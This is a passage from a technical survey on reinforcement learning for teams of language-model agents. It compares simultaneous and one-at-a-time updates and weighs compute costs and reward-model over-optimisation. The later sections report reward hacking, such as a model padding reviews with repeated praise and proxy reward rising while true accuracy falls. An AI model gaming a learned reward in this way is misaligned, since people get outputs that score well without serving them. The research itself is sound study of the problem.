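The main difficulty is the amount of compute needed. If runs vary as much as TeamTR's, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two orders with 80% power takes about nine runs of each order, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 32. Running all six fixed orders nine times each would take 54 runs. If each run used 158 million tokens, as TeamTR did for 40 stages, the total would be about 8.5 billion tokens for a single KL limit. Correcting for comparisons among several orders would require more runs. The test set should also be much larger than the 30 problems of AIME24.

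A cheaper experiment could first show whether two agents interact enough for the order to matter. From one saved checkpoint, train a new planner and a new coder separately, each with the old versions of its teammates. Then measure the reward of four teams: the original, one with only the new planner, one with only the new coder, and one with both. The interaction is

J(both) − J(planner only) − J(coder only) + J(neither)

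In the distance example, the interaction is 0 − 6 − 9 + 5 = −10, which is the coefficient of the term that makes the order matter. If the interaction is close to zero for every pair of agents, the order should have little effect near that checkpoint. With success rates around 50%, estimating the interaction with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 10,000 rollouts for each of the four teams. That is 40,000 rollouts for one pair, fewer than the 49,200 in a single 40-stage TeamTR run. The interaction can change as the team learns, so the measurement would need to be repeated at a few later checkpoints.

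## Updating all agents at once instead

If two agents barely interact, the order of their updates hardly matters, and there is little reason to update them separately. The main objection to one-at-a-time schemes is that, even when agents do interact, updating them all at once still raises the shared reward if the steps are small enough, and it needs only one batch of rollouts.

### Small steps along the gradient

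The gradient of the expected reward J is made up of one gradient per agent, taken with respect to that agent's weights. The probability of the team's messages is the product of the agents' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and each agent's gradient involves only the log-probabilities of its own messages. One batch from the current team therefore gives an unbiased estimate of every agent's gradient, without importance weights. If each agent moves along its own gradient, the team moves along the gradient of J.

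In the distance example, J = 5 + p + 4q − 10pq, and the slopes at p = q = 0 are 1 and 4. A step size of 0.1 moves the agents to p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, which raises the reward from 5 to 6.3. Updating the agents in turn with fresh rollouts takes two batches per stage, so a fair comparison gives the simultaneous scheme two steps.

| Step size | At once, one batch | At once, two batches | In turn, agent 1 first, two batches | In turn, agent 2 first, two batches |
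|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

With small steps, updating all agents at once is faster than updating them one at a time for the same number of rollouts. With a step of 1, both agents switch, then both switch back, and the reward alternates between 0 and 5 forever.

A standard result shows where the change happens. If L limits how fast the gradient g can change, a simultaneous step of size h raises the reward by at least

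h · (1 − hL/2) · ‖g‖²

This is positive for any h below 2/L. L is 10 in the example, so every step below 0.2 is safe. An agent that moves alone has no such limit here, because J is linear in each of p and q when the other is fixed.

In a team of n agents, suppose the slope of the reward with respect to one agent's weights changes at a rate of at most L₀ as those weights change, and at most H as any one teammate's weights change. The limit for all the weights together, L, can then be as large as L₀ + (n − 1)H, so the largest safe step for simultaneous updates can shrink roughly as 1/n. One-at-a-time updates can keep their longer steps, but they need n batches per stage if each update uses fresh rollouts. In the worst case for simultaneous updates, the longer steps roughly offset the extra batches.

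In Kuba and colleagues' bell-curve game, updating both agents at once lowered the expected reward, and this drop also depends on large steps. Their KL limit was 0.5, but with any limit below 0.125, a simultaneous update raises the reward. At TeamTR's limit of 0.01, updating the agents together or one at a time gives exactly the same result, about −0.012.

However, practical steps are often not small. PPO usually makes several passes over each batch, and after the first pass every agent is training with teammates whose policies have already changed. Nobody knows L in advance for a team of language models, and some interactions between agents are strong. For example, if a planner changes its format while the coder learns to read the old one more strictly, the two updates can do harm together even though each would help on its own.

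### Better bounds without updating in turn

CoPPO (coordinate PPO) is an exception to the apparent advantage of one-at-a-time schemes in Wang and colleagues' comparison of improvement bounds. It updates all agents at once from one batch but has the same bound as HAPPO, which updates them in turn. Unlike MAPPO's objective, CoPPO's accounts for the change in the whole team's policy. Updating in turn therefore doesn't explain why HAPPO's bound is tighter than MAPPO's.

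MAPPO's error bound and the largest gain its objective can predict are both proportional to the step size. The bound is twice that gain, so it cannot guarantee an improvement, however small the steps. But the sum of the agents' objectives has the same slope as J at the starting policies, so for small steps the true error must shrink with the square of the step size. The bound is poor more because the proof is loose than because simultaneous updates are flawed.

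### Results on games and simulated robots

The StarCraft II results also do not clearly favor one scheme over the other. The table shows win rates from Wang and colleagues, and the average number of goals in simulated five-a-side football.

| Task | MAPPO, at once | CoPPO, at once | HAPPO, in turn | A2PO, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine maps | 88.7% | 90.5% | 81.9% | 96.9% |
| Map 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8% | 84.4% | 37.5% | 93.8% |
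| Map MMM2 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 51.6% | 98.4% |
| Average of the other seven | 89.3% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 97.1% |
| Football goals | 1.95 | 4.42 | 2.68 | 9.01 |

HAPPO's low average comes from two maps where it did very badly. On the other seven, it was slightly ahead of both simultaneous methods. In football, CoPPO scored more goals than HAPPO. A2PO led throughout, but it also corrects the advantages, clips the team's joint ratio and selects the order in which agents update.

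The gap disappears on easier maps outside that set of nine. All four methods won every battle on 3s_vs_5z, where three units face five. On 2c_vs_64zg, where two units face 64, MAPPO won 98.4% of battles and the others won 96.9%. With scores this high, any method could do only a little better than the rest. The agents in these tests also shared weights, which makes the two schemes less distinct.

A newer version of the benchmark, SMACv2, gives a different ranking. In *ACPO*, Matsunaga, Na and colleagues (2026) tested MAPPO and HAPPO on five SMACv2 tasks, and MAPPO had the higher average return on all five. The difference was 0.03 on one task and between 1.1 and 1.7 on the others.

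### ACPO's joint step

ACPO (agent-chained policy optimisation) updates all agents at once but treats their simultaneous decision as a chain. Agent 1 chooses a probability for each of its actions, agent 2 sees those probabilities and chooses its own, and so on. No agent sees which action an earlier agent draws. If every agent sees the full situation, each can compute the earlier agents' probabilities from copies of their policies, without communication.

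The value estimates also form a chain. Agent i's value network learns to predict the value for agent i + 1, and only the last agent's estimate includes the reward directly. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that, with this setup, the gradient of J splits exactly into one term per agent, so separate updates add up to one step on the joint policy.

In the distance example, agent 2 would see p and could learn to convert only when p is below 0.4. The reward would then be 9 − 9p for p below 0.4 and 5 + p above it. A team stuck at p = 1 with a reward of 6 could discover that p = 0 gives 9, but a small gradient step would not find this, because the reward at first falls as p decreases from 1. The proof that the chained scheme reaches the best joint policy applies to policy iteration on small problems, which, unlike a gradient step, can compare every option.

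Neither ordinary simultaneous updates nor ordinary one-at-a-time updates solve the problem of inferior equilibria. Matsunaga and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The reward is 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 20 if both choose C, and -20 if their choices differ. When both agents start by choosing A 60% of the time, both ordinary schemes end at A with a reward of 5, while ACPO reaches C and earns 20.

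The experiments on larger tasks combined ACPO with PPO and used MAPPO's settings. In a simulated warehouse with 2, 4, 8 or 12 robots, robots trained with ACPO delivered more items than those trained with MAPPO, HAPPO or HATRPO on every task, over ten runs each. ACPO's lead grew with the number of robots and was largest with 12 in the smallest warehouse. The tasks also became harder as the teams grew, so team size may not explain the whole trend.

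ACPO's lead was less clear on SMACv2. Its average return was higher than MAPPO's on four of the five tasks and equal on the fifth, but several differences were smaller than the standard errors. In the warehouse, giving agents the earlier agents' probabilities without chaining the value estimates left performance close to MAPPO's, so the gain came mainly from better credit assignment.

Language-model pipelines already have a chain, because later agents read the earlier agents' messages. They could adopt ACPO's separate value estimate for each point in the chain. They would need less extra computation than ACPO, whose agents have to recompute their predecessors' policies. With 12 agents, this recomputation takes 66 extra network evaluations per decision.

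### Language models trained from one batch

Two systems for training teams of language models update all the models from the same batch. Researchers on both found plain GRPO unreliable and traced the problem to how it calculates advantages.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stronger-MAS* that GRPO is meant to compare responses to the same prompt. In a team, the prompt includes everything the agents have written so far. For example, four complete runs of a coder and a tester share a prompt only at the start. From the second turn, each response has a different history, so comparing the responses mixes the quality of each one with the quality of the history before it.

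Their method, AT-GRPO, samples four responses from the same point at each agent's turn and compares only those four with each other. The run then continues from the response with the highest reward. At the end of the batch, all the models update in parallel. The table shows success rates for teams of Qwen3-8B models with separate weights, trained with AT-GRPO.

| Benchmark | Untrained team | Plain GRPO | AT-GRPO |
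|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 16.0% | 30.0% | 98.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.0% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| CodeContests | 17.6% | 10.3% | 18.1% |
| AIME24 | 36.6% | 33.3% | 57.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 56.5% | 53.2% | 56.6% |

Plain GRPO made the team worse on all six coding and mathematics benchmarks in the study. The team trained with AT-GRPO scored higher than the untrained team on all six, although by only 0.1 points on OlympiadBench.

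AT-GRPO adds a separate reward for each role to the shared reward. For example, it rewards a tester for writing tests that a correct program passes. Its agents also see better situations in training than they would in deployment, because each training run continues from the best of four responses, whereas a deployed team normally gets one attempt per turn.

Zhao and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on a path-planning task. The models solved 96% of the problems when trained together, but 16% when trained separately and then combined. When the jointly trained models swapped roles, they solved 6%. Simultaneous updates can therefore produce specialised agents that depend on each other.

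In Dr. MAS, Feng and colleagues gave each agent its own reward statistics to fix a different fault. If all rollouts together have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and agent k's own rollouts have μ_k and σ_k, plain GRPO multiplies the mean square of the agent's gradient by about

(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

Suppose nine of ten rollouts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a search agent takes part in only two, one of which fails. The mean reward over all ten rollouts is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Normalized with these values, the search agent's messages get an advantage of +0.33 in the successful rollout and −3 in the failed one, so the mean squared advantage is 4.6. If the mean and standard deviation come from the search agent's own two rollouts instead, the advantages are +1 and −1 and the mean squared advantage is 1.

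The problem was worst in a search team of three Qwen2.5-7B models with separate weights. Under plain GRPO, the team learned to stop calling its search agent, and average accuracy was 28.0%, below the 42.1% of a single trained model. Using separate statistics for each agent raised accuracy to 43.8%. Separating only the standard deviations gave 42.9%, and separating only the means gave 39.1%. This team accounts for most of Dr. MAS's 15.2% average gain on search, which falls to about 5% without it.

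Neither fault comes from updating agents at the same time, because a one-at-a-time scheme would have the same problems if it compared responses to different prompts or measured all agents against one mean. The results show that better-computed advantages can make simultaneous training work well, but not whether updating in turn would have worked even better. Correcting for earlier updates can even do more harm than good, as HA-GRPO's high regret in simulated teams showed.

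### When training the whole team helps

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* examines how the results of joint training depend on the team. It covers three workflows:

- **Evaluator loop.** A generator writes an answer, and an evaluator accepts it or sends it back.
- **Voting.** Three generators answer independently, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- **Orchestrator and workers.** An orchestrator plans, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

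The researchers trained each workflow on mathematics and code with Qwen3 models of three sizes, once with a shared adapter and once with a separate adapter for each type of role. They trained all roles together on the final reward. The table compares, in percentage points, teams with separate adapters to one response from a single model that received the same kind of training.

| Workflow | Maths, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Code, 0.6B | Code, 1.7B | Code, 4B |
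|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator loop | +8.2 | +7.6 | +8.6 | +3.5 | +3.3 | −3.0 |
| Voting | −2.8 | +1.0 | +1.6 | +1.3 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Orchestrator and workers | +4.7 | +5.5 | +1.4 | +4.1 | +2.4 | +0.3 |

Each figure comes from one training run, and differences below about two points count as ties in the study. The teams also write several responses where the single model writes one. A stricter baseline is the separately trained model used in every role of the same workflow. Only the evaluator loop with separate adapters beat this baseline, on mathematics at every size and on code at the two smaller sizes.

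The loop worked because the evaluator and generator adapted to each other when trained simultaneously. The evaluator learned to send back unfinished answers, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. This strategy requires both agents to change.

Shared adapters usually learned more slowly than separate ones. Because the training loss was averaged over the tokens of each output, a short verdict counted as much as a long solution, and the roles that wrote solutions got too little of the update. Reweighting the outputs gave shared adapters the same learning speed and peak accuracy as separate ones.

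The three voters shared one adapter, and the aggregator had a separate one. The voters' adapter took three optimizer steps for each step the aggregator's took. After accuracy peaked, the voters' adapter could drift and the team's accuracy could fall. Merging the three steps into one delayed the decline. Someone comparing update schemes could easily mistake the effect of such a difference in optimizer steps for an effect of updating the agents together or in turn.

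### Time, hardware and memory

Updating agents in turn takes longer than updating them all at once, but collecting rollouts usually takes more of the training time than the updates do. In Wang and colleagues' football experiment with four trained agents, the updates took 1 hour 59 minutes with MAPPO and 7 hours 32 minutes with HAPPO. Total training time rose by only 13%, from 34 hours 46 minutes to 39 hours 26 minutes. Across six tasks, HAPPO took 10% to 39% longer than MAPPO, and A2PO took 5% to 60% longer.

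Timings from Zhao and colleagues allow a rough estimate for language models. One training iteration for their two-agent coding team took about 8 minutes for rollouts and 2 minutes for updates on four H100 processors. The table assumes that the two updates ran in parallel and that time is proportional to batch size.

| Scheme | Rollouts | Updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 8 min | 2 min | 10 min |
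| In turn, one reused batch | 8 min | 4 min | 12 min |
| In turn, a full fresh batch for each agent | 16 min | 4 min | 20 min |
| In turn, half a fresh batch for each agent | 8 min | 2 min | 10 min |

The last row resembles how TeamTR kept its overhead low, by giving each update a smaller batch.

How much hardware sits idle depends on how the system assigns processors to models. Zhao and colleagues give each model its own group of processors, so with two models, half the processors would sit idle whenever only one model was training. Feng and colleagues let all models share the processors and move inactive models out of processor memory. Training one model at a time on such a system could use every processor for the current model, which would remove most of the extra two minutes in the second row.

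Updating the models in turn takes less memory than updating them all at once. In a common setup, training all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes per weight, and running the model takes 2. Three 8-billion-parameter models need about 384 gigabytes to train together. If only one trains while the others stay loaded, they need about 160, provided that the extra data kept for training the inactive models can be moved to ordinary memory. The difference is much smaller with adapters because most weights stay frozen.

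### The comparison missing from SAT and TeamTR

The main experiments in SAT (Xie et al.) and TeamTR (Xie et al.) include no baseline labelled as updating all agents at once under the same budget. TeamTR's headline gain of 7.1% is over single-agent and sequential baselines. A diagram in the TeamTR paper illustrates joint updates overshooting the target, but it does not show measured results.

One version of TeamTR may be equivalent to updating all agents at once. It reuses the rollouts from the start of each stage without importance weights. If it also keeps the recorded rewards unchanged, an agent's update doesn't depend on whether its teammates have already changed, so updating the agents in turn gives exactly the same result as updating them at once. This version scored 17 points below full TeamTR on AIME24.

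Even on that reading, the difference combines two changes, because TeamTR both updates agents in turn and collects new data three times as often. A simultaneous scheme could also collect 120 batches and update all three agents after each one, giving each agent 120 updates instead of the 40 it got over TeamTR's 40 stages. For each agent to move about as far in total, each step would be a third as long, which means a KL limit of about 0.001 instead of 0.01. Without that comparison, TeamTR's results support fresh data and limited steps but don't show how much updating one agent at a time adds.

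## When the shared reward comes from human feedback

Most experiments on one-at-a-time training used rewards that a program can compute, which is not possible for qualities such as how useful readers will find a report. For tasks judged on such qualities, the improvement bounds apply to the score from a reward model, which can rise while people's satisfaction falls.

### From comparisons to a team reward

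Raters see two results for the same task and pick the better one. The usual link between their choices and a numerical reward R is the Bradley–Terry model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give it as

P(y_0 preferred to y_1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp( R(x, y_1) − R(x, y_0) ))

where x is the task and y_0 and y_1 are the two results. A reward difference of 1 means that raters choose the better result 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

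For a team, y is the joint result. The raters' choices don't show which agent deserves the credit, so all the earlier credit assignment problems remain. The choices also show only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every result for a task would leave the probabilities unchanged, which does no harm because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

### The KL penalty for several agents

Training on a reward model usually adds a KL penalty that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting model, in addition to any trust region that limits each update. For a single model, the penalised reward is R̂(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π⁰(y | x) ), where R̂ is the learned reward, π⁰ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty.

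For a team, the penalty is a sum over the agents:

R̂(x, y) − β · Σ_i log( π_i(a_i | s_i) / π_i⁰(a_i | s_i) )

Here s_i is what agent i has read and a_i is its message. On average, each term in the sum is one agent's KL divergence from its own starting model on the contexts that the current team gives it. Updating the planner can therefore raise the coder's term even while the coder's weights stay fixed, because the trained coder may respond to the new plans very differently from its starting model.

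If every agent's objective includes the sum of all the agents' divergence penalties, the team still has one shared objective, and the improvement argument applies to it. If each agent is penalized only for its own divergence, an update can improve that agent's objective and still lower the team's.

### What the guarantee covers

Let e = R̂ − R be the reward model's error on a result, and let ē_old and ē_new be its averages over the old and new teams' results. Then

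true gain = learned gain − (ē_new − ē_old)

If the learned reward's error has an average size of at most ε_old under the old policies and ε_new under the new ones, the true gain is at least the learned gain minus (ε_old + ε_new).

Suppose a stage raises the learned reward by 0.05. If the reward model scores the old team's results 0.10 too high and the new team's 0.18 too high, the true reward falls by 0.03. If it scores both 0.10 too high, the errors cancel and the true gain is 0.05, although the lower limit would be −0.15. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about constant errors, which leave the ranking of results unchanged. The harmful errors are those that are larger for the behaviour training favours.

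With a KL penalty, the guarantee covers the learned reward minus the penalty. The penalty is zero at the start, so if this objective never falls, the learned reward stays above its starting value by at least β times the team's total divergence from its starting models. The learned reward can still fall within a single stage if the team moves back towards those models.

### Why small steps don't stop the errors from growing

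A trust region limits how much the average error can change in one update. If the error e always lies between −B and B, an update that changes the distribution of results by a total variation distance of α changes the average error by at most 2Bα. With TeamTR's KL limit of 0.01 and one message per agent in each run, α is at most about 0.07, so the average error changes by at most about 0.14B. But TeamTR's longest training runs had 40 stages, and after five stages of three agents, or 15 updates, these limits already add up to more than 2B, the largest change possible.

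The distance from the starting model can also grow faster than the number of steps. For the bell curves in Kuba and colleagues' game, the KL divergence is half the squared shift in the mean. Forty steps in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.01, give a total divergence of 40² × 0.01 = 16, while forty such steps in unrelated directions give about 0.4. A reward model that consistently favours some feature, such as length, pushes the steps towards the same direction.

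The next example assumes that each stage makes a team's reports slightly longer and more confident. After d stages, the learned reward has risen by 0.02d, while the true reward has changed by 0.02d − 0.0005d².

| Stage | Change in learned reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| 20 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| 30 | +0.60 | +0.15 |
| 40 | +0.80 | 0.00 |

The average error never changes by more than 0.04 in a stage, yet by stage 40 the true reward has lost its whole gain.

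Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi observed a similar decline with a single language model. They replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter reward model so they could measure the "true" reward exactly. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices, then trained a 410-million-parameter language model against those smaller models. In the first round of training, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200.

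Wolf and colleagues also tested whether new preference data solves the problem. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's outputs and trained a new reward model. Combining the data from all rounds worked best, but gains levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the latest policy, divergence accumulated, and the average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

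One-at-a-time schemes normally continue from the latest team, so this result is a reason for caution, although each round ran for 6,000 PPO steps, much longer than a stage in these schemes. Retraining the reward model also changes the objective, so the guarantee that the reward never falls applies only between retrainings.

True performance can also fall early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose. The reported KL divergence was still below 0.01. If this is a per-token average, as is common in training logs, a 300-token answer had a total divergence of about 2. The example concerns proxy rewards in general, not human preferences specifically.

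Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines for direct preference optimisation at high KL divergences.

### How much divergence the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the useful amount of divergence to the number of comparisons. In their model, the true gain is at most

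σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit, and it risks over-optimisation. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

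With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is 13.3, and doubling the data adds only 0.7. A team's divergence is the sum over its agents, so three agents that each reached a limit of 13.3 would total about 40. This may overstate the problem for a pipeline if raters see only the final result, because the relevant divergence is then that of the final result, which can't exceed the team's total and may be much smaller. The formula also assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, whereas real reward models generalise to some extent.

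A trainer can check the true gain directly by asking people to compare the old and new teams' results. Detecting a 55% preference for the new team with 80% power takes about 800 comparisons, and detecting a 52% preference takes about 4,900. Checking every stage would be expensive, and checking every intermediate team would multiply the cost by the number of agents.

### Why the data must include deviations by single agents

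Training can also produce teams unlike any in the preference data. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that an algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium from a fixed set of comparisons if the data cover the equilibrium and every deviation by a single agent while the others keep their equilibrium policies. They call this condition unilateral coverage, and prove that data about the equilibrium alone are not enough.

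The proof uses two games between opponents. The data contain only two joint choices, each with a reward of 0.5 in both games. The first choice is an equilibrium in one game and the second is an equilibrium in the other. The games differ only in the results of single-agent deviations. The data leave these out, so no algorithm can use them to distinguish the games. Whatever policies an algorithm outputs, in at least one of the games the players' possible gains from deviating alone add up to at least 0.5.

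The distance example shows how missing deviations can mislead a team. Suppose raters only compare programs in which neither half converts the distance with programs in which both halves do. The first kind passes five tests and the second passes none. A reward model that gives each agent's switch a separate effect can learn only that the two effects add up to −5. If it splits them evenly, it predicts a reward of 2.5 when one agent switches. A team that starts at 5 and updates one agent at a time would then make no change, even though the true reward would be 6 or 9, depending on which agent switched.

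Comparisons in which only one agent's choice varies would correct this. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) explains that reward estimates from preference data come from differences between two runs, so the data have to cover those differences. If both runs in every pair use the same kind of plan, the comparisons provide no information about other plans.

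The theorem carries over only partly to shared rewards. If the data cover the best possible team, a cautious algorithm can find one almost as good. No agent in that team can gain much by deviating, so the team is close to an equilibrium. But nobody knows the best team in advance, and the data may cover only a worse one.

The intermediate teams provide some of the data that unilateral coverage requires. Each differs from the previous team in only one agent, so raters comparing successive teams' results would see the effect of changing one agent at a time. But unilateral coverage requires deviations from the equilibrium, and it includes all of an agent's alternatives, not just the one that training chose. The data comes closer to meeting these requirements as the team approaches an equilibrium and the trainer tries more variations of each agent.

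Natalia Zhang and colleagues used small game-playing controllers and simulated preferences to test the effect of coverage. The table shows average scores (higher is better) in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and in Reference, where each of two agents knows only the other's target.

| Training data | Overcooked | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Expert teams only | 3.4 | −29.0 |
| 3 parts expert, 1 part random | 35.3 | −18.8 |
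| 2 parts expert, 1 part single-agent deviations, 1 part random | 221.8 | −18.8 |
| Equal parts expert, deviations, weaker teams and random | 238.9 | −18.9 |

In Overcooked, the largest difference came from replacing some of the expert data with runs in which an expert had a weaker partner. In Reference, random runs were enough. The mix of data hardly mattered in a third game, and in a fourth, which required precise movements, expert data mattered more than variety.

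### CORY: two copies that exchange roles

*Coevolving with the Other You* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains two copies of one language model. One copy, the pioneer, answers a query. The other, the observer, sees the query and the pioneer's answer before writing its own. Both receive the sum of the two answers' scores as their reward, and each also receives a KL penalty for its own divergence. The copies swap roles every five iterations so that each also learns to answer without help, and either can work alone after training.

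The pioneer's score is already fixed when the observer writes, so including it in the observer's reward doesn't favor one of the observer's answers over another. For the pioneer, the sum also rewards answers that help the observer. CORY's published algorithm lists the pioneer's update first, but both copies train on data collected before either changes, so the order has no effect and the scheme is simultaneous.

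In one test, GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text. After 100 iterations, ordinary PPO and CORY scored similarly, but PPO's KL divergence was more than twice CORY's. The PPO model had clearly over-optimised the reward, learning to write strings of praise such as "marvelous marvelous splendid marvelous". Without role exchange, CORY's scores stayed high but its divergence rose considerably. The classifier was trained on reviews labelled positive or negative, not on comparisons, although Ma and colleagues describe it as a reward based on human preferences.

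The CORY paper also reports training a compressed version of Llama-2-7B-chat on school mathematics problems with checkable answers. CORY was more stable than PPO and solved 18% of the test problems at the first attempt. CORY's learning rate was ten times PPO's in the main comparison, though PPO became unstable when trained at the higher rate.

### WaltzRL: a conversation agent and a feedback agent

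*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, a method that trains two models to avoid both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One, the conversation agent, answers the user, and the other, the feedback agent, judges whether the answer is unsafe or an unnecessary refusal. If the feedback agent finds either problem, it writes advice and the conversation agent revises its answer once.

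A language model judges each answer, and the conversation agent receives 1 if the answer is safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback agent's reward is the revised answer's score minus the original answer's score. This difference counts only if the feedback agent also judged the original correctly. The original score is fixed before the feedback agent writes, so subtracting it works much like the baselines in COSAC. The two agents' rewards are aligned but not identical, and each agent has its own KL penalty.

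Training has two phases. In the first, the conversation agent stays frozen while the feedback agent learns to judge answers. In the second, both agents update at every step from the same rollouts, and the updates can run in parallel. The table shows the average rate of unsafe answers on three sets of adversarial prompts and the average rate of refusals on two sets of harmless prompts.

| System | Unsafe answers | Unnecessary refusals |
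|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a separate safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Two untrained agents | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL, conversation agent frozen throughout | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL, scored on the revised answer alone | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| Full WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Training both agents nearly halved unnecessary refusals compared with training only the feedback agent. This supports letting both agents adapt, but the comparison doesn't include a version that updates them in turn. Training also made the feedback agent more selective, reducing how often it intervened on ordinary requests from 42.6% to 6.7%.

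### No system combines all three features

Two further methods bring human feedback to teams of agents that are not language models. *M³HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pauses the training of Overcooked agents up to five times to collect written human comments, which a language model turns into reward functions. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward model. All the agents make small random changes to their policies at the same time, and preferences between the old and changed behaviour determine the direction of each update.

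| Method | Trains several language models | Updates them one at a time | Reward learned from human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, TeamTR, COSAC | Yes | Yes | No, mostly checkable answers |
| CORY | Yes | No | No, a sentiment classifier or checkable answers |
| WaltzRL | Yes | No, one agent frozen and then both together | No, a language model as judge |
| Natalia Zhang and colleagues' method | No | No | Yes, but with simulated preferences |
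| M³HF | No | No | No, written comments |
| Dai and colleagues' method | No | No | No, preferences without a reward model |

None of these methods updates several language models one at a time on a reward learned from human preferences. They therefore provide no direct evidence on whether updating the models in turn slows or speeds up over-optimisation of a learned reward.
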